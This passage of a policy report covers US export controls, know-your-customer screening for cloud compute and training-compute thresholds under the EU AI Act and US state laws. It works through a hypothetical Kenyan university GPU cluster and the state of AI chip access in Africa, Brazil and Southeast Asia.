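The scheme also has weaknesses. A customer could split a large project among several accounts or providers, as people once split bank deposits to stay below the $10,000 level at which American banks had to report them. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, though competition law may limit how much they can share. They also accept that some specialised models, such as those that could help design toxic chemicals, are dangerous at much lower levels of compute. Nor would the scheme do much against ordinary hackers, who need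 servers but hardly any AI chips. Egan and Heim therefore mention combining light checks for everyone with thorough ones above the threshold.

The remote access rule of November 2026 adopts part of this idea by not requiring a licence for small amounts of computing power. But its limit is based on chip speed rather than total work, and a data centre operator cannot tell whether the centre is below the limit without knowing where its customers are headquartered. Small customers therefore still have to say where they are headquartered, even when no licence is needed.

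### Customer screening in the H200 rule

BIS has already made KYC checks a condition of some chip exports. Under the January 2026 rule that eased sales of chips such as the H200 to China and Macau, the exporter must get a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. The buyer must block remote access by users such as military and military-intelligence bodies, weapons programmes, and organisations on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign parties.

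The exporter's list of remote users from eight places must also include customers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of the eight. Sudan is not one of them, so the list would not include a Sudanese university that rented H200s in a Shanghai data centre. Under the November rule, however, the same university's use of chips in Nairobi counts towards the limit.

Some of the conditions apply to what users make with the chips. A buyer that rents out the chips needs authorisation from BIS to transfer the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence. This would seriously restrict academic projects, because researchers commonly publish their weights for anyone to download.

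The rule calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures but does not list the documents a buyer must collect. This lets BIS judge each application on its merits, but a consortium that wanted to adopt the same standard would have few details to follow. The conditions do not apply to shipments to Kenya in any case.

### Opening an account for a Sudanese researcher

Even if the 2024 draft became law, it would not directly apply to the example cluster as long as the consortium owned the chips and ran them in Kenya. The consortium therefore has to design its own checks, and its American supplier will probably want to see them. It could, for example, collect the customer data listed in the draft and also check customers against US sanctions lists.

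One applicant is a plant scientist at a public university in Khartoum. She left for Cairo during the war and wants eight chips for a week to train a model that recognises disease in sorghum leaves.

Her passport has expired and she left her other papers behind. The draft's list does not require the consortium to collect an identification number, and the consortium may use methods other than documents to check her identity. A video call with her and her head of department could be enough. An automated service that compares a passport photo with a selfie would probably reject her.

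Nobody owns 25% of a public university, but someone exercises substantial control over it, who might be the vice-chancellor, a minister, or whoever appoints them. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned the leaders of both sides in Sudan's war, including General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who headed the army and the government. The Treasury extends its sanctions to organisations that sanctioned people own by half or more, not to every public body under their political control. A nervous compliance officer could still trace control of a Sudanese public university up to al-Burhan and wrongly conclude that the university is sanctioned too.

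The scientist's name may also be mistaken for one on a sanctions list, because people write Arabic names in Latin letters in many ways and a common name can easily resemble a listed one. A date of birth would usually show whether the two are the same person. The draft does not include one, so the consortium should ask for it, even though this means collecting more personal data.

**Payment.** On a commercial cloud she might fail here, since she has no international credit card. On the example cluster the donor pays.

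**Location.** She lists an employer in Khartoum but logs in from Egypt, which automated software might treat as a sign of fraud. Under the remote access rule, her eight chips count towards the D:5 total wherever she is, because her university is Sudanese.

Nothing in this case legally prevents her from getting an account. A patient administrator could approve her in an afternoon, but software with fixed rules could reject her at almost every step.

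### Opening an account for a Kenyan start-up with a Chinese investor

The second applicant is a company in Nairobi that makes a Swahili voice assistant for farmers. Its founders have passports, tax numbers and a bank account. They can pay by card or mobile money, which the draft's list of payment methods is broad enough to include. Their difficulty is that a Chinese investment fund owns 30% of the company through a holding company in Mauritius.

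The consortium has to look at this stake in several ways, because each US rule defines ownership differently.

| Rule | Ownership test | Result for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal of 2024 (not in force) | People who own or control at least 25%, or have substantial control | Provider verifies the investor only if one person behind the fund meets the test |
| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent | Kenyan customer, so its chips do not count towards the limit; the consortium still has to look into the Chinese stake |
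| BIS's 50% rule of 2025 | Blacklisted parties own at least half | Not covered at 30%, even if the fund is on the blacklist |

The 50% rule extended the restrictions on organisations on the Entity List, and on a related list of military end users, to foreign companies at least half owned by those organisations. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warned in *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* that researching ownership would make compliance slower and more complicated. (This Egan is not the co-author of the KYC scheme.) The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it that November. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it, so the consortium should ask its lawyers whether the rule now applies. The Entity List mainly restricts supplies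 of goods, software and technology, which do not normally include renting out computing time. The 50% rule would therefore matter most if the consortium wanted to give the start-up a machine.

The founders can show who holds the company's shares, because Kenyan companies have had to report their beneficial owners to the national registry since 2020. It is harder to establish who is behind the Mauritian company. The fund may have dozens of investors, and its manager may regard their names as confidential. If the manager refuses to name them, the consortium cannot complete its file, even though the founders have been open.

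The answer can also change after the account is open. If the fund later raises its stake to 60%, it may become the start-up's parent company. The start-up's chips would then count towards the 12 million TPP, and the consortium might have to reduce what it gives to Sudanese or Congolese universities. The consortium therefore needs the founders to promise to report changes in ownership, and it should check again every year. An engineer logging in from Shenzhen would be a reason to ask questions but would not by itself make the company Chinese.

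The plant scientist has problems because she is missing documents, and the start-up has them because its ownership is complicated. A simple passport check would stop her and let the start-up through, although BIS has more reason to care about the start-up.

### Would providers refuse small customers in high-risk countries?

Checking the plant scientist might cost a commercial provider more than the few hundred dollars it would earn from her, so it has a reason to turn her away. Cloud companies do not usually publish how many applicants they turn away or where those people live, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. The 2024 draft would have helped a little by requiring providers to tell the Commerce Department how often they refused an account or failed to verify a customer.

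American technology companies sometimes shut out whole countries. In January 2014, for example, the online course provider Coursera blocked students in Sudan, Cuba and Iran because of US sanctions. However, Coursera was complying with the law as American officials had explained it, not avoiding unprofitable customers, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017.

Banking provides better evidence, though only by analogy. About half of the banking authorities that the World Bank surveyed in 2015 reported that foreign banks were closing the accounts through which local banks make international payments. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an international organisation of central banks, found that the number of such relationships between banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries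 with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, which suggests that risk and the cost of checking it considerably influenced their decisions.

The comparison with banks is limited, because banks have paid fines of billions of dollars for serving the wrong customers, whereas cloud providers have no general KYC rule to break. Cloud customers who pay by card have also already passed a bank's checks. If the United States adopted a KYC rule for cloud providers, enforcement could change their behaviour quickly. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Cloud providers that feared a similar penalty would have a strong reason to avoid doubtful customers, and the smallest accounts would be the easiest to give up.

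A lack of identity documents affects more people, but is probably a smaller problem for AI research. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many are children, and very few are likely to apply for AI computing time. University staff nearly always have some official identification. They are more likely to have trouble because a foreign provider's software does not recognise their document, or because they no longer have it after war or fleeing their home.

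### Letting universities vouch for their users

The consortium can avoid many of these difficulties by checking institutions instead of individuals. Under the 2024 draft, the customer is whoever signs the contract. If the university in Khartoum signs, the consortium verifies the university and the people who control it, and the university decides which of its staff and students may log in. The plant scientist would then use her university account instead of sending her expired passport to Nairobi. Universities in many countries already accept each other's logins for libraries and wireless networks.

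The method also fits the remote access rule, which depends on where the institution is headquartered. A university knows far better than a foreign cloud company whether someone works there. One careful check can cover hundreds of users, so the cost per person is low.

These checks could fail if a university in a war zone had lost its computer staff and former employees' accounts stayed open for years, or if an official pressured the vice-chancellor to admit someone from an intelligence service. The consortium would still need to look for unusual use, confirm the list of users once or twice a year, and be able to suspend one account without cutting off the whole university.

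Vouching does not help people without an institution. A displaced scientist whose university has closed has nobody to confirm who she is, and neither does a self-taught programmer in Port-au-Prince. Another member university could take them on as visiting researchers, provided it knew them. The Kenyan start-up would have to go through the ownership check in its own name, which seems fair for a company with outside investors.

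### The privacy objection

In its comments on the 2024 draft, the i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to internet users around the world who value the privacy of sensitive information. Its members had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, which would have given them extra work, but the objection has substance. Under the draft, an American renting a server only has to show that he is American, while a Kenyan leaves a record of her address, her payments and every login.

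For most customers, the provider would keep the identity record, and investigators would have to ask for it. BIS's draft also requires providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to limit which employees can see them. The reports on AI training are more intrusive because the provider would send a foreign customer's name and details to the US government even if nobody suspected wrongdoing. Researchers in poorer countries would rarely train a model large enough to trigger a report. They might still hesitate to use a service that reports foreigners to the US government, especially if their own government is on bad terms with the United States.

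The greater danger to the plant scientist may come from Sudan's war. A log of her IP addresses shows roughly where she is and when she moves, and either side could misuse it if it leaked. The consortium has little need to keep such logs for two years. To comply with the remote access rule, it has to know how much computing power D:5 institutions receive, which it can show with totals for each university. It could leave the names with the universities, delete detailed login records after a few months unless there is an investigation, and give its supplier only the totals. Kenya's 2019 data protection law is another reason to do this, because it sets conditions for sending personal data abroad.

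## Compute thresholds and the size of a shared allocation

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It applies to each model separately, so the size of the example cluster matters only if someone devotes a large part of it to one model. A university with 50 of the cluster's chips would need about 16 years to reach the European Union's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the whole cluster could reach it in about 290 days.

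### Why laws count training compute

Lawmakers want to find the few models that might cause large-scale harm, ideally before anyone uses them. They cannot test a model before it exists, but its developer can estimate how much compute the training will take. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable first filter available. Their main reason is scaling laws, the pattern that a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly steady rate as developers put more compute into training. The model's abilities also tend to grow, including dangerous ones such as hacking. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford safety testing.

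Besides counting chips and hours, developers can work out the total from the design of the model. For most language models, the formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The formula multiplies by 6 because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token (a short piece of text), and about four more when the training software works out the correction. A small model trained on more text can therefore cross a threshold that a larger one stays under. In examples from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million weights but 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23.

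### The thresholds and their status

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Under the lower one, which comes from the Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indicator, so a weather model stays outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP. The plant scientist's model of sorghum disease would too, however long she trained it.

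The draft guidelines set the indicator at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smaller example models, from academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of those the Act should cover. The change matters for shared clusters because a university with 50 chips would have reached the draft figure in six days but would take about two months to reach the final one.

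The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider (usually the developer) must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawmakers amended the Act that year, but the delays described in the October 2026 update of *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) apply to high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

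California and New York use a higher figure. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, but its final version uses California's definition of a model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version also reserves extra duties for developers with high revenue.

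| Rule | Training compute | Who has the duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicator) | Provider that puts the model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The same | The above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
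| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developer, with more duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Reports on models and safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Developer of a model made or used in New York, with more duties for high revenue | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
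| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Company developing the model | Reports to the government on plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

President Biden's order also had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The example cluster could have reached this in three days, so a project on crop or virus genomes might have had to report to the federal government if the order had applied to it. The order separately required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about a hundred times the 16-bit speed of the example cluster. No federal threshold has replaced the order's.

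### How long the example cluster would take

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s perform:

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day

| Chips working on one model | FLOP per day | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one university's share) | 1.7 × 10^21 | 58 days | 16 years | 160 years |
| 757 (just under the US remote access limit) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 4 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
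| 1,000 (the whole cluster) | 3.4 × 10^22 | 3 days | about 290 days | 8 years |

The Sudanese plant scientist's eight chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a week, or 2% of the EU's lower figure. Even a university running its 50 chips nonstop for a year would perform only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the EU's upper threshold. All the users together would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, but this creates no duty because the work is spread over many separate models. The remote access limit, by contrast, is based on capacity rather than training.

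The whole cluster could cross the upper EU threshold with a single training run of 290 days, but the other users would have no chips for most of a year, so someone would have to approve it deliberately. An eight-year run would be pointless, because chips and methods improve so fast that a team could start several years later and still finish first. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate the longest training run worth doing.

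A consortium might cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold more slowly, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. If the universities trained a shared language model on the whole cluster for a month every year, they would add about 10^24 FLOP each time and reach the threshold after about ten years. If several universities each trained a version of a model and combined the weights, the compute for all the versions would count toward the total.

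The leading companies use far more compute than these amounts. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the example cluster 40 years. Developers rarely publish these figures, so newer models may have used more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year.

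### When a Kenyan consortium would have duties in Brussels

The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that places a model on the EU market. Suppose the six countries' universities jointly train a general-purpose model for Swahili, Hausa, Bengali, Haitian Creole and Lingala, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Act does not apply if they use the model only in their own countries, but it probably does if they put the weights on a public website where Europeans can download them. The Act is limited to "commercial activity", but this can include supplying a model free of charge, so the universities can't be sure they are exempt.

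The Commission says the coordinator of a joint project is usually the provider, which here would be the Kenyan consortium. If a member university trained and released its own model, that university would be the provider, and the consortium would only have supplied the chips.

The consortium's duties depend partly on the model's licence. The Act exempts free and open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from most of the paperwork, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The consortium would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Commission does not accept a licence as open-source if it permits only research or non-commercial use. A university that chose such a licence out of caution could therefore have more duties than if it had let anyone use the model.

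Above 10^25 FLOP the exemption no longer applies, though the provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. A Kenyan model just over the threshold would have a good case, since Grok 4 used about fifty times as much compute. But the consortium would have to prove this, and its duties would continue until the Commission agreed. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a group of universities, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly the cost of renting 1,000 H100s for those 290 days at $2 to $3 an hour each.

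### Adapting an open-weight model

Few universities would train a large model from scratch when they can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new data. Under the Commission's one-third rule, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original.

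By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the one-third limit is 2.4 × 10^23. A Congolese team with eight chips for a week would use less than 1% of that limit. To reach it, the team would need about 5 trillion tokens of text, a third of what the original developer used, and the amount of written Lingala is far less than that.

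The rule is stricter if the team can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original took. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit is then a third of 10^23 FLOP, which 50 chips would reach in about 20 days. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Teams should therefore record the number of weights and training tokens when they download a model, so that they can estimate its compute. A team that crossed the limit would have to document only its own changes, unless the original was a systemic-risk model. The modified version would then also count as a systemic-risk model and carry all the duties that apply to one.

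California has no such fraction. Its 10^26 figure includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Read literally, this could make a university a frontier developer if it fine-tunes, even briefly, a model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and a university with revenue well below $500 million would avoid the heaviest duties anyway. New York, unlike California, exempts some academic bodies, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, but a Kenyan consortium might not qualify.

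### Where training compute misleads

The one-third rule is convenient for universities, but it shows the weakness of compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main training run. Yet *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards the original developer built into the model. Someone who did this to a powerful open-weight model would stay far below the limit.

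Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, also makes compute a less reliable measure of ability. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, so a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from its own compute total.

The Commission's way of counting operations can mislead in the other direction, because it treats all operations equally, whatever their precision. If the consortium switched to 8-bit training, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and still achieved 40% of the peak, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 146 days. The switch would not in itself make the model twice as capable or dangerous.

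The largest gap is in inference, since none of the thresholds Ansari reviews, in the EU, the United States and Britain, includes any duty based on it. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and picking the best. Ansari suggests that with enough extra inference, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24, which the example cluster could complete in a month.

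In a November 2026 test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent the whole example cluster for less than half an hour. A consortium worried about misuse therefore has more reason to monitor how people use finished models than to measure how much training they do.

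*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who has called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, but argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine, and that closer tests should then determine what the developer has to do. This works for models above the threshold, where an evaluation can show that there is little danger, but the threshold gives nobody a reason to examine a dangerous model below it. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

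The figures also depend on honest reporting. A November 2026 open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify their compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A shared academic cluster would be fairly easy to check from its scheduling logs.

### Do thresholds keep poorer countries behind?

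One could object that the thresholds help keep the present leaders ahead, because rich countries attached duties to training leading models only after freely training their own. A developer starting now in Nairobi would have to pay for evaluations, security staff and lawyers that American companies did not need at the same stage.

The usual reply is that the thresholds impose duties but do not forbid training. A provider has to notify the Commission about a large model but does not need permission to train it. The EU can restrict a model in its own market, but this would not stop a Kenyan hospital from using it. The leading companies also carry most of the burden, because they train most of the models above the thresholds.

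The cost of compute supports this reply. Matching Grok 4's training would take about 350 million H100-hours, or $700 million to $1 billion at the same rental prices. That is up to a third of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI capacity in all the poorest countries. A developer that could raise this much could probably pay for safety tests too. For now, a lack of chips and money keeps poorer countries from training frontier models, so removing every threshold would hardly change their position.

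The objection may become stronger with time. Like the remote access limit, a fixed training threshold gets easier to reach as chips improve, so it gradually applies to developers well behind the leaders. Nvidia's newer B300 has about two and a half times the H100's 16-bit speed, and with 1,000 of them the consortium could reach 10^25 FLOP in under four months. Heim and Koessler warn that the requirements could increasingly burden developers with fewer resources. This would be a reason to raise the thresholds, but better training methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower them.

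France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when tens more models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A revenue test like California's would protect poorer developers better than a higher threshold alone, because it would not weaken as chips became cheaper. California's lawmakers also combined oversight with sharing in SB 53, which created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, as AGORA's *California SB 53* records, though the cluster is meant for California, not poorer countries.

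The reply does not work for proposals that would ban large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposed international agreements with such limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the strictest, the example cluster could not spend more than 29 days training one model. Regulators would also license or monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and clusters of more than 16 H100s, so almost any useful shared cluster would need oversight, even one that only served students.

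A ban would also apply to American and Chinese companies, so it could narrow the gap in future training. But unless it covered existing models, companies that had already trained larger ones could keep using and selling them, while no newcomer could catch up. A government in a poorer country would have good reason to ask for access to those models before signing.

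## How much the controls restrict poorer countries in practice

Most poor countries had no advanced AI chips before the United States required a licence to send them any. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no GPUs for rent in any low-income country when they took a census of cloud regions in October 2023. At that time, the American chip controls mainly affected China and Russia. BIS extended them to the rest of Country Group D:5, and to groups D:1 and D:4, the following month. Licence requirements therefore cannot be the original cause of the shortage, but they could prolong it, and since November 2026 they have disrupted projects in Brazil and Southeast Asia.

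### Price, electricity and internet connections

Chips cost about the same to rent everywhere, but incomes differ widely. If a Congolese team rents eight H100s for a week to adapt a language model to Lingala, the 1,344 chip-hours cost between $2,700 and $4,000 at $2 to $3 each. That is 3–5% of a year's economic output per person in the United States, more than a year's output per person in Kenya, and four to six years' output per person in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

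In 2024, the UN Development Programme and Zindi, a network of African data scientists, reported that only about 5% of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. Export licences explain little of this shortage, because hardly any African practitioners would have been importing H100s. They rent chips or do without, and renting was almost unrestricted until November 2026.

Electricity is scarce across much of Africa. Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, nearly as much as all the households in sub-Saharan Africa are likely to use in 2030, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*. But the example academic cluster needs only about 1.5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of Kenya's peak demand, which the grid could easily supply. Over a year it would use about 13 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $2 million to $2.6 million at 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour,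 roughly what Kenyan businesses pay. The universities would need someone to pay that bill every year, and generators for when the power fails.

CSIS also reports that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access. For a researcher using a distant cluster, an unstable connection can be a bigger obstacle than a slow one. A plant scientist with 100 gigabytes of leaf photographs would need about 22 hours to upload them at 10 megabits per second. She could leave the upload running overnight and through the next day, as long as the connection didn't drop.

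Nigeria is a good test of how much licences matter, because chips can go there without a destination licence. It has more than 19,000 technology start-ups, according to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Yet when the essay came out, no large American cloud company had built a full-scale data centre there, though Amazon had opened a small facility in Lagos in 2023. The essay cites high upfront costs, a lack of skilled workers and insufficient demand as reasons American companies and lenders hesitate over such projects.

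Little data on the licences is available, because companies' applications are confidential and BIS does not routinely publish its decisions on AI chips by country. Reuters reported that in fiscal year 2023 BIS took 38 days on average to process an application and refused 2% of nearly 38,000 applications, across all controlled goods and destinations. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of applications waiting. A 38-day delay would matter little to a university that needs a year to prepare its server room, but an open-ended one might lose it the donor's money. The low refusal rate does not show how likely an application for the Congo is to succeed, because suppliers seldom apply when they expect to be refused.

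### Cassava's data centres

Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, has the best-known plan to bring advanced chips to Africa. In March 2025, it announced that it would open an "AI factory", Nvidia's name for a data centre full of its chips, in South Africa by June, followed by Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It planned to install 12,000 GPUs across the five countries for $720 million, a figure that New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) repeats. That is $60,000 per chip, presumably including some of the servers, cabling and buildings.

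By November 2026, the Cape Town site had just over 2,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the total (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) still describes the launch as recent, so Cassava seems to have missed its first date by a wide margin. In September 2026, Cassava also launched a service in Egypt with Vodafone, offering Nvidia computing power to businesses and government bodies (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were apparently still waiting.

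Lack of money is the clearest reason for the slow progress. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Cassava was trying to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the Middle East and the United States, mostly to buy GPUs. The talks might still fail. At $60,000 per chip, the full $1 billion would buy about 17,000 GPUs, while the company's ambition of 40,000 by 2030 would cost $2.4 billion.

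Electricity and buildings are the next constraint. Boyd Chislett, an executive at Cassava, told a conference in Cape Town that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, or about 2.5 kilowatts each. Cassava's Johannesburg site has room for 20 megawatts, enough for about 8,000 GPUs at that rate.

There has been enough demand, at least among customers who can pay. Bannier quotes a manager at Liquid C2, the group's cloud business, who said the AI factories had filled up sooner than expected. Popa reports that Cape Town is running at full capacity. A company seeking a billion dollars has reason to emphasise this, and "full" may mean that customers have booked all the chips, not that the chips are always busy. The reports are still evidence against the idea that advanced hardware would stand idle in Africa, but they do not show whether universities could afford to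 use it.

None of the executives quoted in this coverage blames American licences, though they would probably be careful about complaining in public, because they depend on Nvidia's goodwill and may be courting American investors. The order in which the sites opened also suggests that licences were a minor factor. Of the five countries, only Egypt needs a licence for advanced chips, because it is in group D:4, and Cassava launched there before it reached Kenya or Nigeria. If the Egyptian service runs on advanced chips inside the country, someone must have obtained a licence.

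If Cassava had its headquarters in Zimbabwe, which is in D:5, it would have needed a licence, under a presumption of denial, for every advanced chip it bought in any of the five countries, and could hardly have attempted its plan. The founder's nationality does not matter under this rule.

A smaller South African project also obtained newer Nvidia hardware. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) describes a partnership that is installing more than 50 servers with B300 chips. At up to 60,000 TPP each, 400 of these chips have a combined TPP of up to 24 million, 1.5 times that of the example cluster. The 2023 census found nothing newer than the V100 for rent in South Africa. Investors have therefore brought South Africa much closer to the most advanced hardware in the same three years that the United States tightened its controls.

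### Brazil and Southeast Asia since November 2026

Nvidia responded within a week to the new licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting. Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told customers there that their orders would not arrive. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

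Most local buyers now need a licence, so some delay was unavoidable. But American-owned data centres are exempt, and if Nvidia also stopped deliveries to them, it went further than the rule required. A Thai university that had ordered two servers would wait in the same queue as a data centre built for Chinese customers.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that banks have put loans for related projects on hold and that operators who signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A glut of second-hand chips in Malaysia could help Kenyan buyers, because reexports to Kenya need no destination licence.

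SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more than four times the $3 billion Guterres wants for his fund, but it is a poor measure of the harm to poorer countries. The summary doesn't separate delayed contracts from cancelled ones, or give the countries and customers involved. Much of the lost business was presumably for Chinese companies, which the rule was meant to stop. Malaysian landlords, builders and electricity suppliers lose income when a Chinese tenant leaves, but this is different from a Malaysian researcher losing access to chips.

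Brazil's case centres on a large data centre being built at the port of Pecém in Ceará, a poor state in the north-east. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, plans to use it. BIS never explained why it listed Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries, but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives this project as the most likely reason. By early December, banks were reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for the project, but construction continued, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Portuguese.

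Machado da Costa (2026) points out in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* that the project may need a licence despite the exemption for American owners. If the data centre gave ByteDance more than 12 million TPP, the remote access rule would require a licence whoever owned the machines.

If BIS listed Brazil because of Pecém, the listing is hard to defend, because BIS could already have controlled ByteDance's use of the site through the remote access rule. Listing the whole country also applied the controls to Brazilian universities and hospitals that have nothing to do with ByteDance.

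The governments concerned have different amounts of bargaining power. Gibson (2026) reports in *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* that Singapore has begun talks with the United States about "trusted access" for local companies, while Brazil says it is monitoring developments. Her article mostly reports the views of an investment adviser, who expects the countries that reach an understanding fastest to attract the next round of projects. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the prediction is plausible. The Malaysian state of Johor alone has more than 8,500 megawatts of data centres planned, 85 times what Cassava would need for all its African plans, so American companies have a strong interest in a quick settlement there. They would have little interest in one if BIS added Ghana or Senegal to the list.

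### Chips diverted to China through other countries

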